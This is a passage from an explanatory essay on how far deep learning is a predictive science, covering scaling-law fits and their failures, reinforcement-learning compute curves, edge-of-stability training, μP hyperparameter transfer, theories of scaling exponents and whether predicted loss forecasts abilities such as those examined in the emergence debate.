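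*L* = *E* + (*A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β)^*k*

With *k* = 1 this is the old formula. Any other value lets the effect of model size depend on the amount of data. On the 404 runs, the old formula's average error was 0.8% inside the range of the data and 1.5% for larger models. The new formula cut these errors to 0.4% and 0.5%. For runs with both larger models and more data than any in the fit, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the others. The two formulas also give different values for the best ratio of data to parameters. The gap grows with scale and reaches a factor of about 100 for the largest current models.

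Outsiders often can't tell how good a published scaling law fit is. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided their analysis code. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how far one can extend a scaling law and still expect it to be accurate.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

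All these forecasts are about the first stage of training. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model trains on its own scored answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues wrote in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that companies had greatly increased the compute for this stage while the method remained "more art than science". Their study used more than 400,000 GPU hours to look for a predictable pattern.

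They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a set of mathematics problems held back from training. As compute grows, the pass rate rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (*M* ÷ *C*)^*s*)

*M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.60, an *M* of 5,000 GPU hours and an *s* of 2. It reaches 0.52 after 10,000 hours and 0.58 after 20,000, but another 20,000 hours take it only to 0.59.

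The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which used 100,000 GPU hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and predicted the second half closely. They did the same for many runs of 16,000 hours. This was a much easier test than Marin's, because they were doubling the compute of a run already under way, while Marin extrapolated 300 times beyond its fitted runs to a model that did not yet exist.

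The height of the ceiling depended on the recipe. One change that raised it concerned rounding, which also caused the fault in Rahimi's 2017 story. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains the model round numbers slightly differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Using more precise numbers in the final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet removing this change from the finished recipe, which combined many improvements, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still mattered in a larger one. Researchers could not have predicted either result from an earlier curve.

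A recipe that does better early can have a lower ceiling. Runs that used fewer problems per training step were ahead at first and then fell behind. A team can fit the curve to the early part of two runs and compare their ceilings instead of their current scores. But this works only for recipes that stay stable, and some became unstable in longer runs. Khatri's team did not develop a law connecting reinforcement learning with a model's size and its earlier training, leaving that to future work.

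### Where a scaling law stops applying

In the forecasts that succeeded, the small and large models belonged to one family, learned from one kind of data and followed a fixed recipe. Within those limits, the method works surprisingly widely. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to models that learn from particle collisions instead of text. They predicted the losses of five larger models, which used up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit, and the largest error was 0.66%.

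The physicists had to fit new coefficients, and so does anyone else who changes the kind of model. Diffusion language models, for example, fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), their size and data should grow at about the same rate, as in Hoffmann's rule, but they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as that rule recommends for the same compute.

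The evidence on different kinds of text is less clear. For a model with Gopher's compute, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares a recommendation of 40 billion parameters for the text Hoffmann's team mainly used with one of 73 billion for C4, a public collection of web pages. But the first figure comes from the faulty 2022 fit and the second from a different method, so the text may explain little of the gap. A new fit to C4 gives a floor of about 1.87, close to Besiroglu's 1.82. Better evidence comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality.

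Models with different kinds of post-training do not form one family in this sense. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how well models predict worked solutions to school mathematics problems. This measure followed a much less regular curve across families of post-trained models than across Delphi, whose models all share a recipe.

Hoffmann's formula also fails in extreme cases. With a single token of training data, it gives a loss above 400, although a model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 32,000 tokens that Hoffmann's models used has a loss of only 10.4. Nobody would train a model that way, but many companies now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Videau's team found that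 the standard formula makes some of its largest errors when data and size are so unbalanced. Hoffmann's team also warned that it had fitted runs in which the model saw each piece of text at most about once, so the fit doesn't cover companies that run out of new text and repeat the old.

### What kind of law is it?

Scaling laws are fitted to data, as Boyle's and Kepler's laws were, and Kepler's third law is also a power law. A planet whose average distance from the Sun is *a* times the Earth's has a year that lasts *a*^1.5 Earth years. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year is 1.88 times as long. Newton explained the exponent nearly seventy years after Kepler published the law, and theorists are still trying to derive the exponents of scaling laws.

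Unlike the laws of Kepler and Boyle, scaling laws don't have numbers that stay the same from case to case. Kepler's exponent is 1.5 for every planet and for the moons of Jupiter. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, and at ordinary pressures this is nearly true of air, hydrogen and many other gases. In scaling laws, the estimate of the exponent β rose from 0.28 to 0.37 when a second team fitted the same runs, and a new recipe may change it again.

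Hooke's law for springs may be a closer comparison. Under this law, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, but someone has to measure each spring's stiffness. The law also fails when the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring permanently, and measurements with light weights do not show where that will happen. Scaling laws have the same weakness. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that a fitted power law summarises the conditions under which it was measured and does not by itself identify the mechanism.

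So (c) is false for the final loss of a familiar recipe, and this is a real difference from alchemy. No alchemist could use a hundred small batches to predict, to within 1%, how a batch 300 times larger would turn out. But the prediction covers only the loss, which is an indirect measure of what a model will be able to do. It also has to be worked out again for each new recipe, usually with dozens of small training runs.

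## Is a scientific theory of deep learning emerging?

Fitting a scaling law lets a team predict a model's loss, but it doesn't explain why the curve has its shape or why the exponents have their values. A theory of training would explain both. Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers who mostly work on such questions, argue that one is beginning to emerge. But they also write that theory plays little role in day-to-day deep learning, and they call the training and use of large models "more alchemy than science".

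They call the proposed theory learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that works out how objects move under forces. In training, the moving object is the network's whole list of parameters, and the gradient acts as the force. Just as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule, learning mechanics would deal mainly in averages, such as the loss. It would aim for accurate predictions of typical cases instead of guarantees for the worst case. The proposal requires the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working.

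### Five lines of evidence

Some networks are simple enough to solve exactly. If a designer removes all the nonlinear steps, as in the network Rahimi showed in 2017, the output is just a multiple of the input, but the parameters still interact during training. The smallest example has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and should learn to multiply its input by a number *s*. With the loss ½(*s* − *ab*)², equal starting values and very small steps, the product *p* = *ab* changes at the rate

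2*p*(*s* − *p*)

*p* grows slowly while it is small, then speeds up, and levels off at *s*. Starting from 0.001, *p* reaches half of *s* after about 1.0 units of time if *s* is 4, and after about 3.5 if *s* is 1. A larger network of this kind follows the same curve for each of many patterns, so it learns stronger patterns before weaker ones. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, but theorists have solved only a few special cases of networks that keep their nonlinear steps.

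A second group of results comes from studying imaginary networks of infinite size. Physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules, and it still describes a real litre of gas well. When theorists let the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit, they find two kinds of training, "rich" and "lazy", depending on how strongly they scale down the network's output. Simon and colleagues illustrate them with a 200-neuron network that learns to imitate a 3-neuron one. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, training was rich: its weights (the parameters that multiply a neuron's inputs) grew and clustered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, training was lazy: the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. Lazy networks are much easier to analyse, but they don't learn new features, so calculations based on them often overstate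 how much data a real network needs.

Many theorists assume that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has proved this or stated it precisely. They say the assumption would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that designers could not get any other way.

Their third line of evidence is fitted laws, including scaling laws, and their fourth is theories about hyperparameters. One such theory covers the batch size, the number of examples used for each step. If a team doubles the batch size and the learning rate and halves the number of steps, plain gradient descent follows nearly the same path. For optimisers such as AdamW, theorists have argued that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

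The last line of evidence is that very different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and as language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. Behaviour that many systems share may well have a simple cause, so these similarities are a good reason to look for a theory, though they are not yet part of one. How similar the networks appear also depends on the measure used, and researchers have not agreed on one.

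Three results from the third and fourth lines are precise enough to judge in detail.

### Training at the edge of stability

Whether gradient descent settles down depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Take a loss with one parameter and curvature *S*:

*L* = ½*Sx*²

The slope at *x* is *Sx*, so a step with learning rate η gives

new *x* = *x* − η*Sx* = (1 − η*S*) × *x*

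Every step multiplies *x* by the same factor, and *x* shrinks towards the minimum only if that factor lies between −1 and 1. This requires

*S* < 2 ÷ η

The earlier example *x*² has a curvature of 2, which is why its learning rate had to stay below 1. With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies *x* by −0.8 at each step, so *x* shrinks toward 0. A rate of 0.11 multiplies *x* by −1.2, so it switches sign at each step and moves further from 0.

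The loss of a real network has a different curvature in each direction, and the direction with the highest curvature becomes unstable first. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured this highest curvature while training a small network to classify 5,000 pictures, using all of them to compute each gradient (full-batch training). With a learning rate of 0.01, the stability limit of 2 ÷ η is 200. The curvature rose until it reached 200, contrary to the traditional explanation that training succeeds because the highest curvature always stays below the limit. The parameters then began to swing more and more widely, as in the one-parameter case, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped.

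After this point the loss kept falling, though unevenly, and the curvature stayed at or just above 200. On a simple quadratic loss, training would have failed. In another run the team lowered the learning rate partway through, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The curvature immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit. The team found the same behaviour in many kinds of network. A small enough learning rate avoids it, but in one comparison training then took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

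Alex Damian and others later explained why training recovers. Suppose the curvature *S* in the loss ½*Sx*² is itself a parameter that training can change. The slope of the loss with respect to *S* is ½*x*², so each step also lowers *S* by

½η*x*²

When the curvature is above the limit, the swings in *x* grow. These swings reduce the curvature in proportion to the square of their width, so a swing ten times as wide has a hundred times the effect. Once the curvature falls below the limit, the swings shrink and the curvature can rise again. Textbook analyses did not capture this because they usually treat curvature as fixed over a step.

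Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this explanation into a way to predict the path of training. The individual swings are often chaotic, so they predicted only the average path:

direction of travel = −(gradient of the loss + ½ × average squared swing × gradient of the curvature)

The method derives the average squared swing rather than fitting it to data. If following the loss alone would raise the curvature by 3 units in a given time, the swings must lower it by 3, and only one average squared swing does this. The method also predicts that the swings add ½*Sx*² to the loss, which equals *x*² ÷ η at the edge, where *S* is 2 ÷ η. Removing the swings would therefore lower the loss, which fits the drop that developers see when they reduce the learning rate near the end of a run.

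The team compared real training with the predicted path, starting both from the same parameters, for six kinds of network, including a transformer. The two generally stayed close for thousands of steps. A simpler prediction that ignored the swings was accurate until the curvature reached the limit, then drifted away from the real path. The team also correctly predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the swings. They extended the method to RMSProp, a simplified relative of AdamW, and found that RMSProp moves towards regions of low curvature, where it can take larger steps. With this effect removed, their equations predicted slower training.

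This is much closer to physics than to a recipe, since it gives numerical predictions for whole training runs without any fitting. But calculating the predicted path takes far more computation than training the network, so the team could only do it for small networks. The theory also covers only full-batch training, while developers of large models compute each gradient from a small sample of the data. With small batches, the curvature does not settle at a fixed value, although the batch size and learning rate still influence it. The predictions get worse at high learning rates, and they are generally less accurate for the kind of loss used in language models than for a simpler loss based on squared errors.

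The original derivation was also informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same average path as a formal limit of gradient descent under certain conditions. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes different equations that also reproduce how the curvature overshoots the limit and then settles, which the earlier equations smooth out. The largest remaining gap is that nobody can explain why the curvature of realistic networks rises in the first place. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

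Jeremy Cohen co-led this work and is one of the fourteen authors who present it as evidence of an emerging theory. An outsider might therefore give the measurements less weight in judging the field as a whole, though Cohen's role in both is no reason to doubt the measurements themselves.

### Tuning a small network to set up a large one

The second result is more useful in practice. People usually look for good settings on small models, but this works only if the best settings stay the same as the model grows, or change in a known way. With the usual set-up, they don't stay the same. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues increased the width of a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, and the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest one.

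A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose every input has a size of about 1, and one AdamW step moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that helps. With 256 inputs, the neuron's total changes by

256 × 0.001 = 0.256

With 8,192 inputs it changes by 8.192, or 32 times as much. To keep the effect of a step the same, one has to divide the learning rate by 32:

new learning rate = old learning rate × (old width ÷ new width)

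The random starting weights need a different rule. Some are positive and some negative, so they mostly cancel, and the total of *n* random terms grows only with the square root of *n*. The usual set-up allows for this by making the starting weights smaller as the width increases, but does not adjust the learning rate. Yang and Hu had earlier worked out rules for every layer, called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. These rules keep the changes in each layer large enough to matter but small enough not to explode. The table shows what happens when the width doubles under an optimiser such as AdamW.

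| Layer | Starting weights, usual set-up | Starting weights, μP | Learning rate, usual set-up | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Middle | ÷ √2 | ÷ √2 | Same | ÷ 2 |
| Last | ÷ √2 | ÷ 2 | Same | ÷ 2 |

With μP, the base learning rate that worked best for an image classifier of width 128 also worked best at width 8,192. The team found the same stability in transformers, then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the main training run. GPT-3 may have been a weak baseline, since Wen, Hall and colleagues later found that copying its learning rate made AdamW much slower than necessary on a small model. Still, the method avoided tuning the large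 model directly, which would have been impractical.

The rules have a clear theoretical basis only for changes in width. Experiments on transformers suggest that settings also carry over to deeper networks, larger batches or longer training. Settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer, and the theory does not guarantee that the same settings will suit different data.

Theory also doesn't fully explain why hyperparameter transfer works so well. It describes infinitely wide networks, and real ones are often narrow compared with the amount of data. If the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as networks get wider, settings will eventually carry over, but possibly only at widths that nobody uses. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) distinguishes how much worse a narrow network is than an infinitely wide one from how much the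 infinitely wide network would lose by using the narrow one's best settings. Theory alone doesn't guarantee it, but in practice the second quantity shrinks much faster than the first as width grows, so a small network's best settings can work well in a large network even when the small one performs much worse.

Proofs so far cover only simple cases. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as networks get wider, but only for linear networks. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) notes that existing theory mainly describes early training, when the starting weights still dominate, and argues that weight decay therefore needs its own rule for scaling with width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that learning rate transfer works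 mainly early in training unless developers adjust the weight decay.

Even so, researchers keep extending the rules to other network designs and optimisers. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) lists examples, including the version that Qiu and colleagues used when they found that Muon kept its advantage in larger models.

### Why scaling laws have the exponents they do

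Theorists have proposed several explanations for scaling laws. One is that the data vary in only *d* independent ways, so halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^*d* times as many examples, and learning gets slower as *d* increases. Another is that text requires a huge number of separate skills, a few common and most rare. A model learns the common ones first, and each further increase in size or data adds rarer ones. A third is that networks store more features than they have room to keep separate, and wider networks reduce the resulting interference.

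Each of these can produce a power law, so finding one doesn't help to choose between them. Some researchers have even found power laws in networks trained on artificial data with no obvious power law in it, such as random walks on a graph. Simon and colleagues therefore regard predicting the exponents in advance as the decisive test. They say that no existing framework can do this reliably in realistic settings, but mention recent progress in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026).

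This theory covers models limited only by the amount of training text. It uses two properties of that text. The first is how much the preceding tokens help predict the next one. Someone who sees the last 20 tokens can usually guess better than someone who sees the last two, but each additional token helps less. The uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*u*), where *n* is the number of visible tokens. The second property is how strongly two tokens *n* positions apart are related, which falls in proportion to *n*^(−*c*).

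A model can use a distant token only if it has seen enough text to distinguish a real relationship from coincidence. In a sample of *D* tokens, coincidences have a typical size of about 1 ÷ √*D*. The greatest useful distance is therefore the one at which the two are equal:

*n*^(−*c*) = *D*^(−1/2), so *n* = *D*^(1/(2*c*))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the remaining uncertainty at that distance determines the loss. Putting this *n* into the first property gives

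loss above the floor ∝ *D*^(−*u*/(2*c*))

For TinyStories, a collection of short AI-written children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured *u* = 0.325 and *c* = 0.88. The predicted exponent is

0.325 ÷ (2 × 0.88) = 0.185

Ten times as much text should therefore cut the loss above the floor by about 35% and let the model use context from nearly four times as far back. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the measurements were 0.265 and 0.94, which give an exponent of 0.141 and a predicted cut of about 28% for the same increase in text.

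The team then trained transformers of two designs on different amounts of each text, and the losses closely followed the predicted slopes. They also tested the proposed mechanism, which implies that curves for different context lengths should have the same shape once rescaled by *u* and *c*, and the curves nearly did. This is stronger evidence than a matching slope alone, because a wrong mechanism could easily produce one correct number by chance.

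The final formula has no free parameters, as Cagnetta and colleagues say, but they estimated *u* from the losses of language models already trained on the largest amount of text. They found similar values with several kinds of model, which suggests that *u* is a property of the text. Still, someone with a new collection of text would have to train at least one good model before predicting how the loss falls with more data. The correlations in WikiText also fell at two rates, and the team used only the first, which covered the distances in their experiments.

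The test was small by industry standards. The useful context was only a few tens of tokens, while leading models can take in more than 100,000 and train on trillions. The theory also gives no exponent for the number of parameters, so it accounts for only one of the two shrinking terms in Hoffmann's formula. Cagnetta and colleagues also raise the testable possibility that a broad class of deep networks shares the same exponent on the same text. If so, a better design within this class would lower the whole curve without making it steeper.

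### Could such a theory be impossible, or pointless?

Simon and colleagues answer several objections, the first being that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, that many physicists and mathematicians have joined the search, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Chemistry fits this pattern, since eighty years passed between Lavoisier's list of elements and Mendeleev's table. But alchemists also searched for a long time without success, so a slow start is compatible with either success or failure.

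Another objection is that language models are too complicated for any theory that starts from basic equations. The authors agree that a theory of them will take considerable time, but they don't think a theory has to cover a whole model to be useful. Engineers can use the width rule, for example, without knowing what a model has learned. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly notes that chemists understand very well what fire is, even though nobody can predict which fragment of a burning log will become the first ember to float away.

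The supplement gives less reason to expect a theory of today's models than a theory of intelligence in general. It argues that a "chemistry of AI" is possible in principle but far off, and that there may be no short and complete description of how a system like ChatGPT works. The same behaviour could arise in a thousand different places inside the network, for unrelated reasons. If this is right, a theory could describe training accurately without explaining most of what a particular model has learned.

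One objection is that a theory of parameters and gradients is at the wrong level, because people care about what models do. Simon and colleagues reply by comparing the study of neural networks to three sciences. Learning mechanics would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers open up a trained network and try to identify the parts that produce its behaviour, would be the biology. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be the psychology. They think all three are necessary, but admit that the physics is the furthest from the psychology.

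The comparison is reasonable, but making it means accepting much of the objection. Biologists did not derive animal behaviour from physics, and the middle level is not yet well established in AI. For example, interpretability researchers often talk about the "features" in a network without an agreed mathematical definition of the term. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics can provide one. They also accept the related complaint that the field needs a theory of data, but reply that it needs a theory of learning too. The work on exponents already combines the two, since it starts from measured properties of text.

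The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. In April 2026 the authors thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the problem, and expected the main advances to come from human scientists working with AI. A result published that October weakened this reply. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refutes two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

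In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation, as Sophie Huiberts describes them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared the same month, as did a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three researchers who published that method, quoted in Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, credited AI with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work.

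These problems were stated exactly, and experts could check a proposed proof. Some open questions about deep learning are similar. For instance, AI might soon extend the proof of learning-rate transfer to networks with nonlinear steps, and it can test a formula for scaling exponents against measured curves. Other questions are about finding the right concept, such as what counts as a feature or when two networks have learned the same thing, and a proof checker can't settle them. Still, the autumn results are a good reason to expect faster progress than the authors did, at least on the mathematical parts. Their other replies remain valid: partial theories are useful now, and people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, whoever finds it first.

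### Measured against chemistry

Deep learning comes closer to passing the test about shared quantities than the other tests drawn from the history of chemistry. Curvature and learning rate are defined as exactly as the loss, but researchers still use competing measures of what a network has learned.

There are still few rules for combining parts, and one of them, the width rule, applies only to changes in width. Gavranović uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together, to describe many network designs and training methods in one language. He treats each part of a network as something with adjustable parameters that passes outputs forward and corrections back. The result is more a notation for describing networks than a way to predict how training them will turn out.

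Deep learning theory has a better record of predicting unseen cases than the word "alchemy" suggests. Cohen and his colleagues could predict the curvature at which training would become unstable, and Yang's group could predict a suitable learning rate for a model they had never tuned. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated slopes that agreed with their training runs. A single conflicting measurement could have counted against any of these results, as it could have against Mendeleev's prediction of gallium's density. But no one has yet derived all three from one set of principles. Claim (b), that nobody can explain why the methods work, is therefore too strong for some parts of training but still roughly right for the whole.

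The field does worst on the test of knowing where its laws apply. Researchers have found several conditions that make their predictions less accurate, such as a high learning rate, but mostly by experiment. Cohen, Damian and colleagues leave to future work the exact conditions under which their predicted path is accurate. Until someone finds them, an engineer who raises the learning rate has to run the real training to find out whether the theory still holds.

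## Does a predicted loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

A team that can predict its model's loss to within 1% may still not know whether the model will be able to solve an equation or repair a program. Loss is generally a useful guide to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same text to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. But it also notes that the relation between loss and a given ability is sometimes unpredictable, and that a lower loss can go with a worse score.

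A model can have the same loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question whether or not it chooses that answer. Suppose there are four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.30, so its loss on that option is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. It chooses a wrong answer if it gives the other three 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, but the right one if it gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. The score depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong options, which the loss on the right option doesn't measure.

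### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the results of small models.

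Arithmetic is one example. On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 68 billion, so the jump in one family would have been a poor guide to where it would come in the other. On MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

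Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when shown a single example. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM then passed the test at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design. The lack of improvement in models up to GPT-3's size had been poor evidence of how a model as large as PaLM would perform.

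Some methods also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step improved its answers to mathematics problems only if the model had about 100 billion parameters or more. Teams usually try new ideas on small models first, and a team that did so with this one would have had good reason to drop it.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and an answer earns a point only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent of each other, then

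score = *p*^10

The table also shows the result for a task of a hundred steps.

| Accuracy per step | Score on ten steps | Score on a hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 adds more than twice as much to the score on a ten-step task as raising it from 0.80 to 0.90, though the two increases in accuracy are about the same size. A model therefore seems to have little ability on the longer task until it is almost perfect at each step.

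Schaeffer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, the larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They then scored the same answers by how many symbols were needed to correct them, and the scores improved smoothly with model size. They also added more test questions and found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance.

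They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which Jason Wei had listed many sudden jumps. Over 92% of those jumps occurred under one of two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the model's answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. For LaMDA, they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose. A family of small networks got steadily better at reproducing pictures, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when a picture counted as reproduced only if its error was below a chosen cut-off.

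Small models' success rates can be too low for an ordinary test to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports how often six models of different sizes solved one hard problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The three smallest, with up to 0.2 billion parameters, never solved it. The success rate was 0.06% at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.19% at 0.9 billion and 0.81% at 1.5 billion. With one attempt each, all six models would almost certainly have scored zero, and the test would have missed the thirteenfold rise across the three largest.

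### What the scoring rule does not explain

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. They agreed that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, and showed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answers fell while the scores were still near chance. But they couldn't use this to calculate the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

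Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained when the scoring rule changed. They tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, at many points during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve noticeably only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. The scoring rule therefore can't explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that language models might also have genuinely emergent abilities.

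If an ability always appeared at the same loss, researchers who could forecast the loss could also forecast when the ability would appear. But they learn what that loss is from models that have already reached it, so this method could help them predict the ability in later models but not in the first.

Smooth progress on each step also doesn't make the final result easy to forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts a per-step accuracy of 0.95 and the true value is 0.97. This is close, but over ten steps the predicted score is 60% and the actual score is 74%. Over a hundred steps the figures are 0.6% and 4.8%, so the model succeeds eight times as often as predicted. The formula is also only approximate, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, because mistakes aren't independent. A model that notices and fixes its errors can do much better than *p*^10.

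Users can't choose a scoring rule that gives partial credit. A program with one wrong line may not run, and knowing that 99% of its lines are correct is little help to someone who needs it to work. Partial scores are more informative for forecasting, but what people can do with a model often does change quickly.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind before it finished training GPT-4. As well as the loss, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It fitted the formula

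average of −ln(pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*)

where *C* is compute and α and *k* are constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, so that −ln(0.10) is 2.3, and suppose that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this number by 0.6. The pass rate then goes from 10% to 25%, 44% and 61% as compute grows a thousandfold. The logarithm turns what looks like an irregular rise into a simple curve.

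OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI registered this forecast before training ended, and it concerned something closer to a useful ability than the loss. But the formula needs a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI could fit it only to problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore covered abilities that small models already had to some degree, and left out the hardest problems, where a sudden jump would have been most likely.

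OpenAI also reported that performance on one task, Hindsight Neglect, was hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 loses $89 on average, so taking it was a bad decision even if the person won. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better, which is the opposite of what anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted.

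### How often benchmark scores follow the loss

HumanEval and Hindsight Neglect are single examples, chosen by the company that built the model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how common each kind of result is. It used an earlier study of 46 tasks, which had proposed a simple law: the score is a straight-line function of the loss once the loss is suitably transformed, for instance by raising *e* to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.58 then becomes about 13, which matches the earlier figure of a 1 in 13 chance for the correct token. If a fall in the transformed loss from 13 to 11 adds four points to a score, a fall from 11 to 9 should add another four.

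Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

Lourie and colleagues also found that apparently harmless choices could change the trend. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their losses on the same text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, models trained on two collections followed the same line when this shared text was web pages, but one collection looked much better than the other when it was computer code. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection seemed better.

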